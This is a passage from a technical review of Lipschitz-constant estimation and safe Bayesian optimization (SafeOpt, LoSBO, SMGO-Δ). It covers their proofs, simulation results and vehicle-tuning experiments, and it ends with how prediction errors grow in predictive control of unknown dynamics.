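Some estimators extrapolate beyond the steepest slope in the data. Wood and Zhang's 1996 method treats observed slopes as random draws from a distribution whose upper end is L*. It takes the largest slope from each of several batches, fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and uses the fitted upper end as its estimate. This requires a slope distribution with a regular shape near its upper end and enough samples to reveal that shape.

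A rare steep stretch violates both requirements. Suppose f has a slope of 1 over 99.9% of its range and 10 over the rest, and we estimate local slopes from 100 randomly placed pairs of nearby samples. The probability that every pair misses the steep stretch is about 90%. When that happens, all the measured slopes are 1, and nothing in the data would lead the fit to return a value near 10.

*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates the Lipschitz constant from a smoothed histogram of slopes. The estimator computes the slopes between all pairs of readings, spreads each one out with a kernel, and returns the largest slope at which the resulting density is at least a small number β. Smoothing places some density above the steepest observed slope, so the estimate is usually higher than that slope. This margin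 depends on the kernel width and β, neither of which depends on what f does between the samples.

In their tests, the margin was large enough to keep the estimate above the true constant in all 100 runs on each of five one-variable benchmark functions, with 100 or 500 exact readings and β no larger than 0.01. For the hardest of these functions, which has a constant of 8.378, the average estimate fell from 8.97 with 100 readings to 8.51 with 500, so the margin shrinks as data accumulate.

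Their theorem on sample complexity proves less than this. For a twice continuously differentiable function with D inputs, sampled exactly and uniformly at random, it states that some pair of n samples has a slope of at least

(1 − δ)L* − C · δ

with probability at least 1 − 3exp(−nκδ^(2D − 1)), where C and κ are constants. To halve δ at the same probability, the engineer needs twice the samples in one dimension and 128 times as many in four. The theorem limits how far the steepest observed slope falls short of L*. It does not show that the smoothed estimate exceeds L*, so the probability that Chakrabarty and colleagues attach to their stability guarantee has only empirical support.

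They also assume that the steepest part of the function lies within the region the samples span. Their example is 1.5 sin(q), which is steepest at zero with a slope of 1.5. A constant estimated from records between q = 0.5 and q = 1 would be about 1.3, however many readings they contained. Past data from cautious operation are likely to miss the steepest part in the same way.

The constant C points to an assumption that does give a deterministic upper bound, a limit on curvature. Suppose f has one input and its second derivative never exceeds K in size. Between two neighbouring samples a distance s apart, the slope of f differs from its average there by at most Ks/2. Across the sampled range, L* is therefore at most

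max_i (|y_(i+1) − y_i| + 2E)/s + Ks/2

for evenly spaced samples. The noise term, 2E/s, grows as the spacing shrinks, while the curvature term falls. The best spacing is 2√(E/K), where the two terms together add 2√(EK) to the steepest measured slope. With E = 0.01 and K = 4, the engineer should compare readings 0.1 apart and add 0.4. The result is certain if K is valid, but no finite data set can establish K either. A curvature limit is worth using only if the engineer knows more about curvature than about slope.

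Keslin's method handles normally distributed noise by replacing the strict consistency test with a statistical one. It takes several readings at each sampled input and computes their mean and standard deviation. For any candidate function, it adds up the distances between the candidate and these means, each divided by the estimated standard error. For the true function, this total follows a known distribution, that of a sum of absolute values of t-distributed variables. The method returns the smallest Lipschitz constant for which some function has a total below a chosen quantile of that distribution.

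Despite the paper's title, the result is a lower confidence bound, which Keslin argues converges to L* as the number of sampled inputs grows. Keslin suggests that raising the permitted error rate makes the bound more likely to overestimate L*, and that it could therefore serve as an upper bound "in some sense". But a permitted error rate of 95% guarantees only that the estimate is at or below L* at least 5% of the time. The estimate can still be below L* almost always if the function has a narrow spike.

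### The Hölder exponent

As the braking example showed, readings can pass the consistency test even when the assumed Hölder exponent is too high. An engineer can plot differences between readings against distance on logarithmic scales and look for a slope of α, but noise obscures the differences at small distances, where the exponent matters most.

The function f(x) = √x has no finite Lipschitz constant on the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose the readings are exact, but the engineer allows for E = 0.1. Two readings taken a distance d apart then differ by at most √d, which never exceeds 0.2 + 1.25d. The false assumption that L = 1.25 therefore passes the consistency test for any number of readings.

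### Can an engineer know L at all?

Since the data cannot supply an upper limit, the case for Lipschitz bounds depends on whether engineers can find one elsewhere. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) doubt that they can. They agree that it is unrealistic to assume a known RKHS norm, as standard safe optimization does, but object that the method of Fiedler and colleagues replaces the norm with two other unknowns, the Lipschitz constant L and the noise bound E. They write that estimating L is "similarly nontrivial as estimating RKHS norms".

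Fiedler and colleagues had already set out the opposing view, arguing that L has a clear meaning, that control engineers often assume a Lipschitz constant, and that physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation can supply it. They concede that practitioners have to judge this case by case. Tokmak and colleagues are right about estimation from data, since the spike argument applies to every estimator, but Fiedler and colleagues do not propose to estimate L from the safety-critical trials.

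In a footnote, Tokmak and colleagues give an example that can test both positions. A system's state is multiplied by a parameter a at every step, and an engineer measures its distance from equilibrium. The system is stable at a = 0.9999, but at a = 1.0001 the state moves away from equilibrium exponentially, so a change of 0.0002 in a eventually makes a very large difference to the measured distance.

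The constant is finite in a real trial because the trial has a fixed length. If the state starts at a distance of 1 and the trial lasts 100 steps, the final distance is a^100 and its slope with respect to a is 100 · a^99. That slope is 100 at a = 1 and about 1.25 million at a = 1.1. If the search range extends to 1.1, a valid global L is easy to calculate but far too large to use. At a = 0.98 the final distance is 0.13, and with L = 1.25 million this result would certify only values of a less than one millionth away from 0.98.

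The engineer can do much better, because L only has to hold where the system is safe. Suppose the final distance must not exceed 1. Every setting up to a = 1 is safe, and the slope over that range is at most 100. Starting from a safe setting, the function changes at a rate of at most 100 until it reaches the limit, so the steeper slopes beyond the limit don't affect the bound. The trial at 0.98 then certifies settings up to about 0.9887, and two more trials, each at the edge of the certified range, extend this to 0.9991.

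The argument works for any continuous function on a convex domain. It weakens the objection considerably because, as Tokmak and colleagues observe, the steepest slopes often lie in the unsafe region. But the engineer still must know the slope in the safe region. If the adjustable parameter is a controller gain and each unit of gain changes a by b, the Lipschitz constant is 100|b|. This formula gives a valid L only if the engineer also has a reliable upper limit on b, which might come from the range of possible masses and motor torques.

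In Calliess's simulation of a rolling fighter aircraft, the unknown function is the roll acceleration without control input, which depends on roll angle and roll rate. LACKI's estimate of L rose from 1 to 2.60 during 50 seconds of simulated flight, with a new reading every 0.005 seconds. At the starting state, an angle of 3 and a rate of 6 in the model's units, the published equation has a slope of about 3.7 in its steepest direction under the Euclidean distance, so the estimate was still too low after about 10,000 readings. A single flight supplies few pairs of readings that lie along the steepest direction, so even readings taken very close together in time can lead to an underestimate of the slope.

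Bounding the equation's derivatives gives a better answer, L ≈ 5.1, as long as neither the angle nor the roll rate exceeds 6 in size. If all the coefficients could be up to twice as large, as in Calliess's randomized runs, the valid constant is about 10.1. This method needs no flight data, but the engineer must trust the form of the equation, the range of the coefficients and the limits on the state. Without a limit on the roll rate, no single L would be valid, because the equation contains the cube of that rate.

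The engineer can get L from a simulation when no simple equation is available, and can safely simulate settings that would destroy the real machine. But simulation runs are also samples, so a spike can still lie between them unless the engineer can bound the derivatives of the simulator's equations.

The simulator may also differ from the machine. If it is always within g of the true function and has Lipschitz constant L_s, the lower limit from a real reading becomes

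y_i − E − 2g − L_s · d(x, x_i).

Using a simulator that predicts the car's margin to within 0.05 metres therefore reduces the certified margin by 0.1 metres. Average accuracy on past tests does not establish the bound g, which has to hold for settings the engineer has not yet tried.

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the RKHS norm from data and accept a probabilistic guarantee. They generate random functions that fit the readings and use the norms of these functions to set an upper limit. The method assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the same distribution. In the simplest version, the true norm then has a 1% probability of exceeding the largest of 99 random ones. They acknowledge that this assumption amounts to a prior on the unknown function, and suggest that the approach could also estimate Lipschitz constants. An engineer would then have to defend the distribution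 of random functions instead of a number for L.

### Where the noise bound comes from

Sensor specifications are the usual starting point for E. Some error sources, such as rounding, have strict limits. A 12-bit converter that covers a range of 10 metres has steps of about 2.4 millimetres, so rounding adds an error of at most about 1.2 millimetres. Offset, temperature drift and nonlinearity also belong in E, but many data sheets quote a typical or root-mean-square error for these, and the actual error can exceed that figure.

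The measured quantity often combines many sensor readings. In the car example, the engineer records the largest sideways deviation over a lap. If each position reading is within E of the truth, the recorded maximum is within E of the true maximum at the moments when readings were taken. Gaps between readings can add further error, because the car may drift farthest between two of them.

Repeated measurements at a fixed input can show that E is too small, because E must be at least half the difference between the largest and smallest readings. An upper limit requires an assumption about the shape of the noise. If the noise is uniform and independent, 19 readings show with 99% confidence that E is at most 1.43 times this half-difference. This limit fails if the sensor has a constant offset, which only calibration against a more accurate instrument can detect.

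Clipping a sensor's readings to a fixed range does not necessarily bound its noise. If a sensor can only report values between 0 and 2 metres, its errors are unbounded when the true value can lie outside that range. When a larger value means more safety, a reading clipped at the upper end is harmless for certification, because the true value can only be higher, apart from ordinary sensor error. A reading clipped at the lower end may greatly overstate the safety margin, so the engineer should not use it in the lower bound.

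### Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise

No finite E bounds Gaussian noise, so any fixed value turns the deterministic guarantee into a probabilistic one. With E set at three standard deviations, the probability that the noise exceeds E in at least one of 100 independent readings is about 24%. At four standard deviations it is 0.6%. To keep the total risk at 1%, E has to be about 3.9 standard deviations for 100 readings and 4.9 for 10,000. Gaussian noise is therefore a modest problem in practice, provided the engineer knows the standard deviation and states the failure probability.

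Heavy tails require a much larger noise bound. Suppose the probability of an error larger than E is (s/E)³ for every E above some scale s. The same 1% risk then requires E to be about 22s for 100 readings and 100s for 10,000. A learner that keeps collecting data would have to keep widening its band.

One can limit the errors jointly instead of limiting the error in each reading. For Gaussian noise with known standard deviation σ, Malherbe and Vayatis suggest keeping every Lipschitz function whose squared misfits sum to at most σ² times the chi-squared quantile at a chosen probability. This set contains the true function with that probability. However, a function in the set can have all its misfit at a few readings. At the 95% level, a function that fits every other reading exactly can miss one reading by up to 4.3σ when there are 10 readings and by up to 11σ when there are 100.

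A single reading that is too high by more than the noise bound E can cause a safe learner to certify an unsafe region. The lower bound is the largest of the limits from the data points, so accurate readings elsewhere do not correct the error. If a reading is too high by E + 0.2 and the Lipschitz constant L is 4, the certified radius around it is 0.05 too large.

The consistency test detects an outlier only if another reading conflicts with it. Deleting one of the two readings restores consistency, but the engineer needs evidence of a sensor fault to know which to delete. If L is too small, the reading that looks like an outlier may be the only one taken in a real dip.

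## Simulations and vehicle tests of safe optimization

After choosing L and E, an engineer still needs a rule for picking the next trial from the settings certified as safe using the data. With a good rule, the engineer finds a well-performing setting in few trials.

### SafeOpt

In 2015, Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced SafeOpt, which many later methods build on. It keeps a GP model of f and starts from at least one setting known to be safe. In each round, the GP gives an interval from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x) for every setting x, and SafeOpt intersects it with the intervals for that setting from earlier rounds. A setting x' joins the safe set if some x in the set has a lower limit of at least h + L · d(x, x'). SafeOpt therefore needs both a Lipschitz constant and a valid lower limit from the GP.

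Inside the safe set, a setting could be the best one if its upper limit is at least as high as every lower limit in the set. A setting could enlarge the set if a reading as high as its upper limit would certify a new setting as safe. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval among these two groups. If β is large enough, it avoids unsafe settings and converges to the best setting it can safely reach, both with high probability.

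Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they know of replaces the proven value of β with a heuristic, typically a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. To test the effect on the bounds, they generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings from each. With β = 2, the band failed to contain the whole function for about 27% of the data sets, and the rate varied widely between functions. All the readings came from one quarter of the input range, which made the test harsh, but a safe learner also has to extrapolate from a small region.

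### LoSBO

Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO) changes one step of SafeOpt. After a reading y at x, it adds to the safe set every setting x' with

y − E − L · d(x, x') ≥ h,

which is a ball around x with radius (y − E − h)/L. The GP still picks the next trial from the safe set, but it no longer has any influence on what belongs to that set.

Every trial is then safe, by induction. The first trial comes from the starting set, which is safe by assumption. Suppose the safe set contains only safe settings when a reading y arrives from x. Any setting x' that this reading adds satisfies

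f(x') ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x') ≥ h,

so the enlarged set also contains only safe settings, and the next trial comes from there. Apart from the starting set, this is the region where the lower bound function l(x) is at least h. Fiedler and colleagues do not present the argument as new, and they note that Sergeyev and co-workers had studied a deterministic variant of SafeOpt in 2020, for functions on an interval and without a GP.

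The safety proof does not use the GP, so the guarantee still holds if the kernel is wrong or if the user changes β or refits the kernel's parameters during the run. In SafeOpt, any of these can invalidate the safe set.

Suppose the safety threshold h is 0, the noise bound E is 0.1, the Lipschitz constant L is 2, and settings range from 0 to 1. If a trial at setting 0.3 gives a reading y of 1.0, the true value exceeds the threshold by at least y − E − h = 0.9. Dividing by L gives a radius of 0.45, so every setting from 0 to 0.75 is safe. If the next trial, at 0.75, gives a reading of 0.5, the radius there is 0.2 and the safe set extends to 0.95.

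With L = 4, the first radius would be 0.225. In five dimensions, halving the radius cuts the ball's volume by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, so overestimating L slows the search much more when there are many parameters. Underestimating L is worse because the ball can then include unsafe points. If the engineer uses L = 2 and the true constant is 3, f can be as low as 0.9 − 3 · 0.45 = −0.45 at the edge of the first ball, below the threshold of 0.

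The same proof covers Hölder-continuous functions, for which the radius is ((y − E − h)/H)^(1/α). With H = 2 and α = 1/2, the margin of 0.9 gives a certified radius of about 0.20. Doubling H divides this radius by four and, in five dimensions, divides the volume of the certified region by 1,024.

LoSBO's guarantee applies to f, but the user sees only the noisy reading y. Near the edge of the safe set, f may be just above h while the reading falls below it, which looks like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. To prevent these false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the true noise bound. At every newly certified setting, f then exceeds h by at least the true noise bound, so no reading there can fall below h. The same choice protects the user when the noise includes real disturbances.

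### How far the safe set can grow

A reading at x can be too low by as much as E, so the guaranteed radius is only (f(x) − 2E − h)/L. The certified set is therefore sure to grow only from settings where f exceeds h + 2E. If every reading were too low by exactly E, all certified settings beyond the starting set would have f ≥ h + 2E. A valley where f dips to h + E would then stop the learner as an unsafe gap does, even though every setting in the valley is safe.

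If the noise is random and reaches its upper limit, repeated readings can remove this obstacle. The radius at a setting depends only on the highest reading there, and with enough repeats that reading approaches f(x) + E, which brings the radius close to (f(x) − h)/L. Repeating readings requires extra trials and does not help the learner cross an unsafe gap.

If L is too large, the learner approaches the safety limit more slowly. Suppose there is one parameter, the readings are exact, and f falls toward h at a steady rate s. At a setting with margin m, the limit is m/s away and the certified radius is m/L, so each trial at the edge of the safe set covers a fraction s/L of the remaining distance. If L is twice the actual slope, four trials cover more than 90% of the distance. If L is ten times the slope, covering 90% takes 22 trials, which may be more than the engineer can run.

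SafeOpt's convergence proof does not carry over to LoSBO, because it relies on the safe set growing as the GP's intervals shrink. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are pathological cases in which LoSBO fails to explore properly, although they did not observe one. This could happen if the GP wrongly predicts, with narrow intervals, that f drops to the threshold near the edge of the safe set. The settings there would stop being candidates, and LoSBO would never try them. Raising β widens the intervals and restores these candidates at no risk, but the user has to notice that the search has stalled.

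### A million simulated runs per algorithm

Fiedler and colleagues compared the algorithms on 100 random functions of one variable with an RKHS norm of 10. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run, and placed the threshold so that part of each range was unsafe. Final performance is the height of f above the threshold at the recommended setting, as a percentage of the maximum. They tested four versions of SafeOpt, one with β = 2 and three with a β computed from an assumed bound on the norm.

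| Algorithm | Runs that failed to start | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

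With β = 2, SafeOpt broke the safety limit in about 39,500 of its million runs, and in more than a quarter of the runs on the worst function. With the correct norm bound, no run broke the limit, but nearly a third never started exploring.

A short calculation suggests why. The proven β is at least as large as the norm bound, here 10. With a kernel scaled to k(x, x) = 1 and the assumed noise variance of 0.01, the GP's standard deviation at the starting point is about 0.1 after one reading. This puts the lower limit about 1 below the mean, and after 20 readings at the same setting it is still more than 0.2 below. LoSBO subtracts only E, which was 0.02, so it can expand from starting points where SafeOpt with a valid β gets stuck. LoSBO used β = 2 to choose its trials, which is too optimistic for functions of this kind, but in LoSBO the optimism only encourages exploration.

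LoSBO's runs had no violations, which follows from the proof. Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function on a fine grid and enlarged it by 10%. For uniform noise of up to 0.01, they set E to twice the largest possible error. The runs therefore test how well LoSBO performs when its assumptions hold, but not whether an engineer can find a valid L for an unknown function.

In the experiments, SafeOpt became unsafe when given a norm bound a quarter of the true value. LoSBO was not tested with a quarter of the true L. With that error, f could be as low as h + m − 4m, or 3m below the threshold, at the edge of a ball with a proven margin of m. The table therefore shows that LoSBO is better when both methods have correct information, but not which method degrades more with a bad guess.

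The starting points were also favourable, because Fiedler and colleagues drew each one from the interval around the function's maximum on which f stays at or above h + E. No unsafe gap separated the start from the best setting, so the final performance of 90.90% does not measure how often a learner would get stuck in a safe region that excludes the best setting. It is also unclear which noise was used for each figure in the table. The preprint describes Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 for SafeOpt's runs on the worst function and uniform noise of at most 0.01 for the later comparisons, and E = 0.02 is a valid bound only for the uniform noise.

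In a further test, SafeOpt became unsafe even with the correct norm when the length scale of the GP's kernel was four times the true one. The length scale is the distance over which f is assumed to change noticeably. The March 2024 preprint reports violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the worst function's rate cannot be lower than the average. If at least one is right, the worst function's rate was at least 9.43%, far above the 1% that the method was supposed to allow.

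A length scale one fifth of the true value reduced the performance of both algorithms more than the overestimate did. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference. LoSBO's safe set does not depend on the kernel, so none of these errors could make it unsafe.

### Tuning the car

For the steering controller, Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to handle several safety limits, each with its own Lipschitz constant and noise bound, and a performance measure separate from those limits. A setting is safe if the data certify it for every limit. The data can come from different laps, so one lap can prove that the car stays on the track at a given setting and another that it does not oscillate there.

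As printed, one formula in the paper places the ball calculated from the latest reading around every setting in the previous safe set. That would be unsafe, because a large margin at a good setting does not guarantee that the neighbours of a poor one are safe. The paper's proof uses only the ball around the setting that the car tried.

The car did not stop between laps, so the algorithm had to choose each new setting while the previous one was still being driven. For the unfinished lap, it added a provisional data point to the GP, using the GP's mean as the measurement. This discouraged a second trial at almost the same setting. The algorithm computed the safe set from finished laps only, so the guarantee still held.

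Menn and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with one, two and three free parameters and 100 runs per experiment. They estimated the Lipschitz constants from simulated laps on a grid of settings and from their knowledge of the controller. With every parameter scaled from 0 to 1, their estimates were L = 10 for the track limit and L = 3 for the turning-rate limit. They set E to 0.1 metres for the track limit and 0.1 radians per second for the turning-rate limit, without explaining the choice.

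Neither their method nor SafeOpt-MC, a version of SafeOpt for several limits, violated a limit in these simulations, so the results show no safety advantage for either. The two performed about equally well when each waited for a lap to finish before choosing new settings. With two or three parameters, the variant that chose settings during the lap did better than both. Refitting the GP's parameters during optimization brought no consistent gain and made the final results more variable. In earlier studies by other groups, such refitting had led to violations with SafeOpt-MC.

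The noise bound on the turning rate made the method very cautious. The margin for this limit is 0.2 minus the largest turning rate, so it can never exceed 0.2, which equals 2E. The safe set is therefore never guaranteed to grow, and a lap certifies new settings only if the measured turning rate stays below 0.1. Even if the car did not turn at all, the certified radius would be only (0.2 − 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.033. If the actual errors were small, the algorithm in effect kept the car to half the permitted turning rate, which may help explain why no run broke the limit.

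The bound for the track limit may instead be too small. The GP for that limit used 0.1 as its noise level. If that were a realistic standard deviation for Gaussian noise, about a third of the laps would have errors larger than E.

On the real car there were two experiments:

| Vehicle experiment | Free parameters | Trials | L for the track limit | L for the turning-rate limit | Improvement over its starting point |
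|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 15 | 4 | 1.5 | 70% |
| Second | 3 | 13 | 10 | 1.5 | about 28% |

Menn and colleagues chose these constants from expert knowledge and what they learned in simulation. They used half the simulation value for the turning rate, even with all three parameters free, and gave no reason. The first experiment started from a cautious setting of 0.3, explored nearly the whole safe set and found its best setting close to the boundary. The second started from safe settings found in the first. If it used the same noise bounds as the simulations, no lap could certify a radius above 0.067, and all 13 laps together could add at most 1.6% of the three-dimensional search space. The 28% improvement would then have come from a very small region around the starting point.

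None of the 28 laps broke either limit. This is encouraging, since another group had earlier tuned one parameter of a race car with safe Bayesian optimization and reported some violations. But the statistical evidence is weak. Even if the laps were independent, 28 safe laps would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to about 10% per lap. Menn and colleagues also did not run a competing algorithm on the car, so the tests cannot show that the Lipschitz rule kept the car safe.

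During the vehicle tests, a fault in the communication protocol sent some false readings to the optimizer. Menn and colleagues later recovered the true values from the car's logs and describe the method as robust to the errors. But the guarantee does not cover readings that are too high by more than E, so the safe outcome shows only that these particular errors did no harm. Checking each transmitted value against the log before the optimizer uses it would be better.

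The car tests were the first use of a LoSBO-type algorithm on real hardware. In a January 2025 extended abstract, Fiedler and colleagues listed automotive tuning, multiple constraints and high-dimensional problems as ongoing work. GP-based safety remains more common. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) still call it common to model the unknown functions with a GP and allow trials only where they are safe with high probability.

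### More than three parameters

SafeOpt and LoSBO need a finite list of settings because they check every setting to find candidates that could enlarge the safe set. With 100 values per parameter, the list has a million entries for three parameters and a trillion for six. Fiedler and colleagues consider such methods impractical beyond about three parameters.

Their alternative, LoS-GP-UCB, does not use the list. It searches each of LoSBO's certified balls separately for the setting with the highest value of μ(x) + βσ(x), using an ordinary local search from a few starting points in each ball. These searches can run in parallel. The algorithm then tries the best setting found in any of the balls. The safety proof is unchanged because it doesn't depend on how the algorithm picks a setting from the safe set.

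LoS-GP-UCB's simpler rule may explore too little. A setting at the edge of the safe set can be worth trying just to expand the set into a better region, and the rule doesn't account for that benefit. In a test on 100 one-dimensional functions with 1,000 runs each, LoS-GP-UCB performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with a valid β.

For higher dimensions, Fiedler and colleagues used standard test functions with two and six inputs and a Gaussian bump with ten. They ran the algorithm 100 times on each, with 100 trials per run, and compared it only with random search from the same starting points. Random search is a weak baseline, and the bump is an easy problem. For any threshold, its safe settings form a single ball around the peak, so the learner never has to cross unsafe settings to reach the peak. They again took L from the true function. For the bump, exp(−4‖x‖²), calculus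 gives L ≈ 1.72, but an engineer with an unknown ten-parameter machine would have to find a bound another way.

A better search inside the balls also cannot make them larger. With L = 2 and a proven margin of 0.9, a reading certifies a ball of radius 0.45, which in ten dimensions fills less than 0.1% of the unit cube. The learner can still improve by moving its balls step by step toward better settings, but it cannot expect to explore the whole safe region.

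### Estimating the constants during the search

*SMGO-Δ* (Sabug, Ruiz and Fagiano, 2022) presents a method for optimization with unknown constraints that uses the same upper and lower bound functions without requiring the user to know L. The method estimates each constraint's constant as the steepest slope between any two readings so far, as in Strongin's rule. Its lower bound may therefore be too high, and it can violate the constraints. Sabug and colleagues accept this because they designed the method for problems where a violation is tolerable and still produces a useful measurement.

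The user controls the caution through a risk factor Δ between 0 and 1. When the algorithm looks for an improvement near the best setting found so far, it considers only settings where

Δ · m(x) + (1 − Δ) · l(x) ≥ 0,

where l is the lower bound on the constraint, m is the midpoint of the two bounds, and the threshold is zero. Suppose the band at some setting runs from −0.4 to 1.0, so the midpoint is 0.3. With Δ = 0 the algorithm rejects the setting, because the lower bound is negative. With Δ = 1 it accepts the setting, because the midpoint is positive. The decision changes at Δ ≈ 0.57.

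Even Δ = 0 gives little protection early in a search. The algorithm begins with a small positive guess for L, so its lower bound is almost flat after one reading. If that reading is safe, nearly the whole range can look safe. LoSBO with a valid L, by contrast, is most restrictive at this stage.

Sabug and colleagues remark that Δ = 0 would guarantee safety if the user knew upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants and had a safe starting point. For this to be true, SMGO-Δ would also have to confine exploration to the certified region. At present, when it finds no promising setting near the current best, it explores by choosing among all its candidates, including those that fail the test above. Each candidate's score contains a term that grows without limit until the candidate is tried, so the algorithm eventually tries every one. Sabug and colleagues use this to prove that the algorithm converges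 to the best setting anywhere, even when unsafe settings lie in between. That proof would no longer apply if exploration were confined to the certified region.

*Optimization tools for Twin-in-the-Loop vehicle control design* (Dettù, Formentin and colleagues, 2023) shows the drawback of the weaker protection in a simulated vehicle. The researchers tuned three parameters of a controller that helps a sports car follow the driver's steering. The simulated car made a double lane change and then a sudden steering input at 120 km/h. The constraint limited its sideslip, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves, to 4.5 degrees. The researchers compared SMGO-Δ, with Δ = 0.5, to constrained Bayesian optimization, which models the constraint with a GP. They ran each method ten times, with 60 trials per run.

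SMGO-Δ found somewhat better controllers than the GP method and chose each trial in about 0.024 seconds, compared with 0.44, but it broke the sideslip limit more often. Dettù and colleagues attribute the additional violations to the search soon switching to exploration when it began from a nearly optimal controller. In a simulator, a trial that breaks the limit only uses computing time, but on a road at 120 km/h it could end in a skid.

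## Proofs and simulations for controlling unknown dynamics

Unlike a safe optimizer, a controller has to predict a whole sequence of states, so errors carry over from one step to the next.

### How prediction errors build up

Suppose the state follows x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + w_k, where u_k is the control input and w_k is a disturbance, such as a gust, of size at most w_max. The data are recorded transitions from states and inputs to next states. The function f has one output for each state coordinate, so each coordinate gets its own pair of bound functions. If we measure distances in the max-norm, the error bound for the whole state is the largest half-width among the coordinates. The noise bound E must include w_max because every recorded next state contains a disturbance.

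The controller predicts with the midpoint function m, so that p_{k+1} = m(p_k, u_k). Let r_k be a limit on the distance between the true state x_k and the predicted state p_k. One step later, the difference between them is

x_{k+1} − p_{k+1} = [f(x_k, u_k) − f(p_k, u_k)] + [f(p_k, u_k) − m(p_k, u_k)] + w_k.

The first bracket is at most L · r_k, by the Lipschitz condition. The second is at most the half-width at the predicted state. If b is the largest half-width plus w_max, then

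r_{k+1} = L · r_k + b.

If the initial state is known exactly, this gives r_k = b(L^k − 1)/(L − 1) for L ≠ 1. With b = 0.05, r_k after ten steps is about 1.30 for L = 1.2 and 0.33 for L = 0.9. After 20 steps it is 9.3 for L = 1.2, while for L = 0.9 it never exceeds 0.5.

More data reduces the half-width b but barely lengthens the useful horizon when L is above 1. For L = 1.2, halving b eventually adds about four steps at the same accuracy. With four state and input coordinates in total, halving b takes about 16 times as much data, even with exact measurements.

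Sampling more often does not help either. If the controller runs twice as fast, L per step falls from 1.2 to about 1.095, but covering the same time takes 20 steps instead of 10. When sensor noise dominates b, each step still adds about 0.05, and the final limit rises from 1.30 to 2.7.

The recursion is often too pessimistic, because it adds L · r_k even where the data show that f is nearly flat. Suppose the state lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and the bound functions keep f between −0.05 and 0.05 there. The next state, before any disturbance, is then within 0.05 of zero, but the recursion with L = 1.2 allows it to be up to 0.41 away. To use the tighter bound, the controller has to maximize u and minimize l over a region at every step, which takes much more computation than evaluating them at one input.

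For Hölder dynamics the recursion becomes

r_{k+1} = H · r_k^α + b.

With H = 1, α = 1/2 and b = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 after one step, 0.11 after two, 0.34 after three and 0.59 after four. A Lipschitz system with L = 1 and the same b reaches only 0.04 after four steps. The Hölder limit eventually levels off, here at about 1.02, but better data barely reduce it. Cutting b by a factor of 100 lowers the four-step limit only from 0.59 to 0.32, whereas the Lipschitz limit would fall by a factor of 100. Long horizons are therefore of little use for a system whose exponent is 1/2, unless feedback or a better model limits the growth.

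### Predictive control with tightened limits

A controller that only keeps the next state within its limits can make a later violation unavoidable. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026) gives an example with a position and a velocity, both limited to the range from −1 to 1. At each step the position increases by the velocity, and the input changes the velocity by at most 0.5. From position 0.5 and velocity 0.4, a controller that uses as little input as possible does nothing, and the position becomes 0.9. One step later it is 1.3, whatever the controller does. Braking by 0.4 at the start would have stopped the system at 0.9.

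Model predictive control avoids such traps by planning N steps ahead and requiring the plan to end in a *terminal set*, a region where a known control law can keep the state within limits indefinitely. When the model is uncertain, the controller also tightens the limits. If the state must stay between −1 and 1, the predicted state after j steps must stay between −1 + r_j and 1 − r_j. With L = 1.2 and b = 0.05, the allowed range is ±0.175 after eight steps and empty after nine. With L = 0.9, it is still ±0.67 after ten.

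The controller plans again at every step, so we also need to know that a feasible plan will still exist next time. The usual proof reuses the old plan. After the first input, the true state differs from its prediction by at most b. Keep the remaining inputs and predict again from the true state. The midpoint function is itself L-Lipschitz, so after j steps the new prediction differs from the old one by at most L^j · b. The old plan kept a distance of r_{j+1} from the limits at that moment, and

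r_{j+1} = r_j + L^j · b.

The new prediction therefore still keeps a distance of r_j, which is exactly what the new plan requires.

The old inputs end one step early, so the known control law for the terminal set has to supply the last one. The new prediction at that point may lie up to L^(N−1) · b outside the terminal set. The control law must bring every such state back into the set in one step without breaking the tightened limits. For N = 10 and b = 0.05, it has to correct deviations of up to 0.26 when L = 1.2, but only up to 0.02 when L = 0.9.

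In the Hölder case, the same argument needs wider margins. A first deviation of b grows to H · b^α, then to H · (H · b^α)^α, and so on, and the controller must tighten the constraints by the sum of these terms. With H = 1, α = 1/2 and b = 0.01, the sum after four steps is 0.99, compared with the error bound of 0.59. The recursion for r_k is enough to keep one plan safe but does not guarantee that the next plan exists.

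New data collected during operation shift the midpoint function and can push the new predictions past the old margins. The old bounds are still valid, so the controller can keep using them and following the old plan until it finds a feasible plan with the new bounds.

Canale, Fagiano and Signorile applied set membership models to nonlinear predictive control in 2014. The componentwise Hölder rule of Manzano and colleagues gives smaller margins when only some inputs affect the state strongly. This may explain the larger range of workable starting states in their case study.

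### Kinks and plateaus

Most solvers for predictive control follow gradients, so they can step back and forth across a kink in the bound functions without settling.

A second problem with a large, cautious Lipschitz constant L is that the predicted curve turns into plateaus with steep steps between them. This happens because the midpoint prediction approaches the value of the nearest reading as L grows, as Maddalena and Jones (2020) prove in *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates*.

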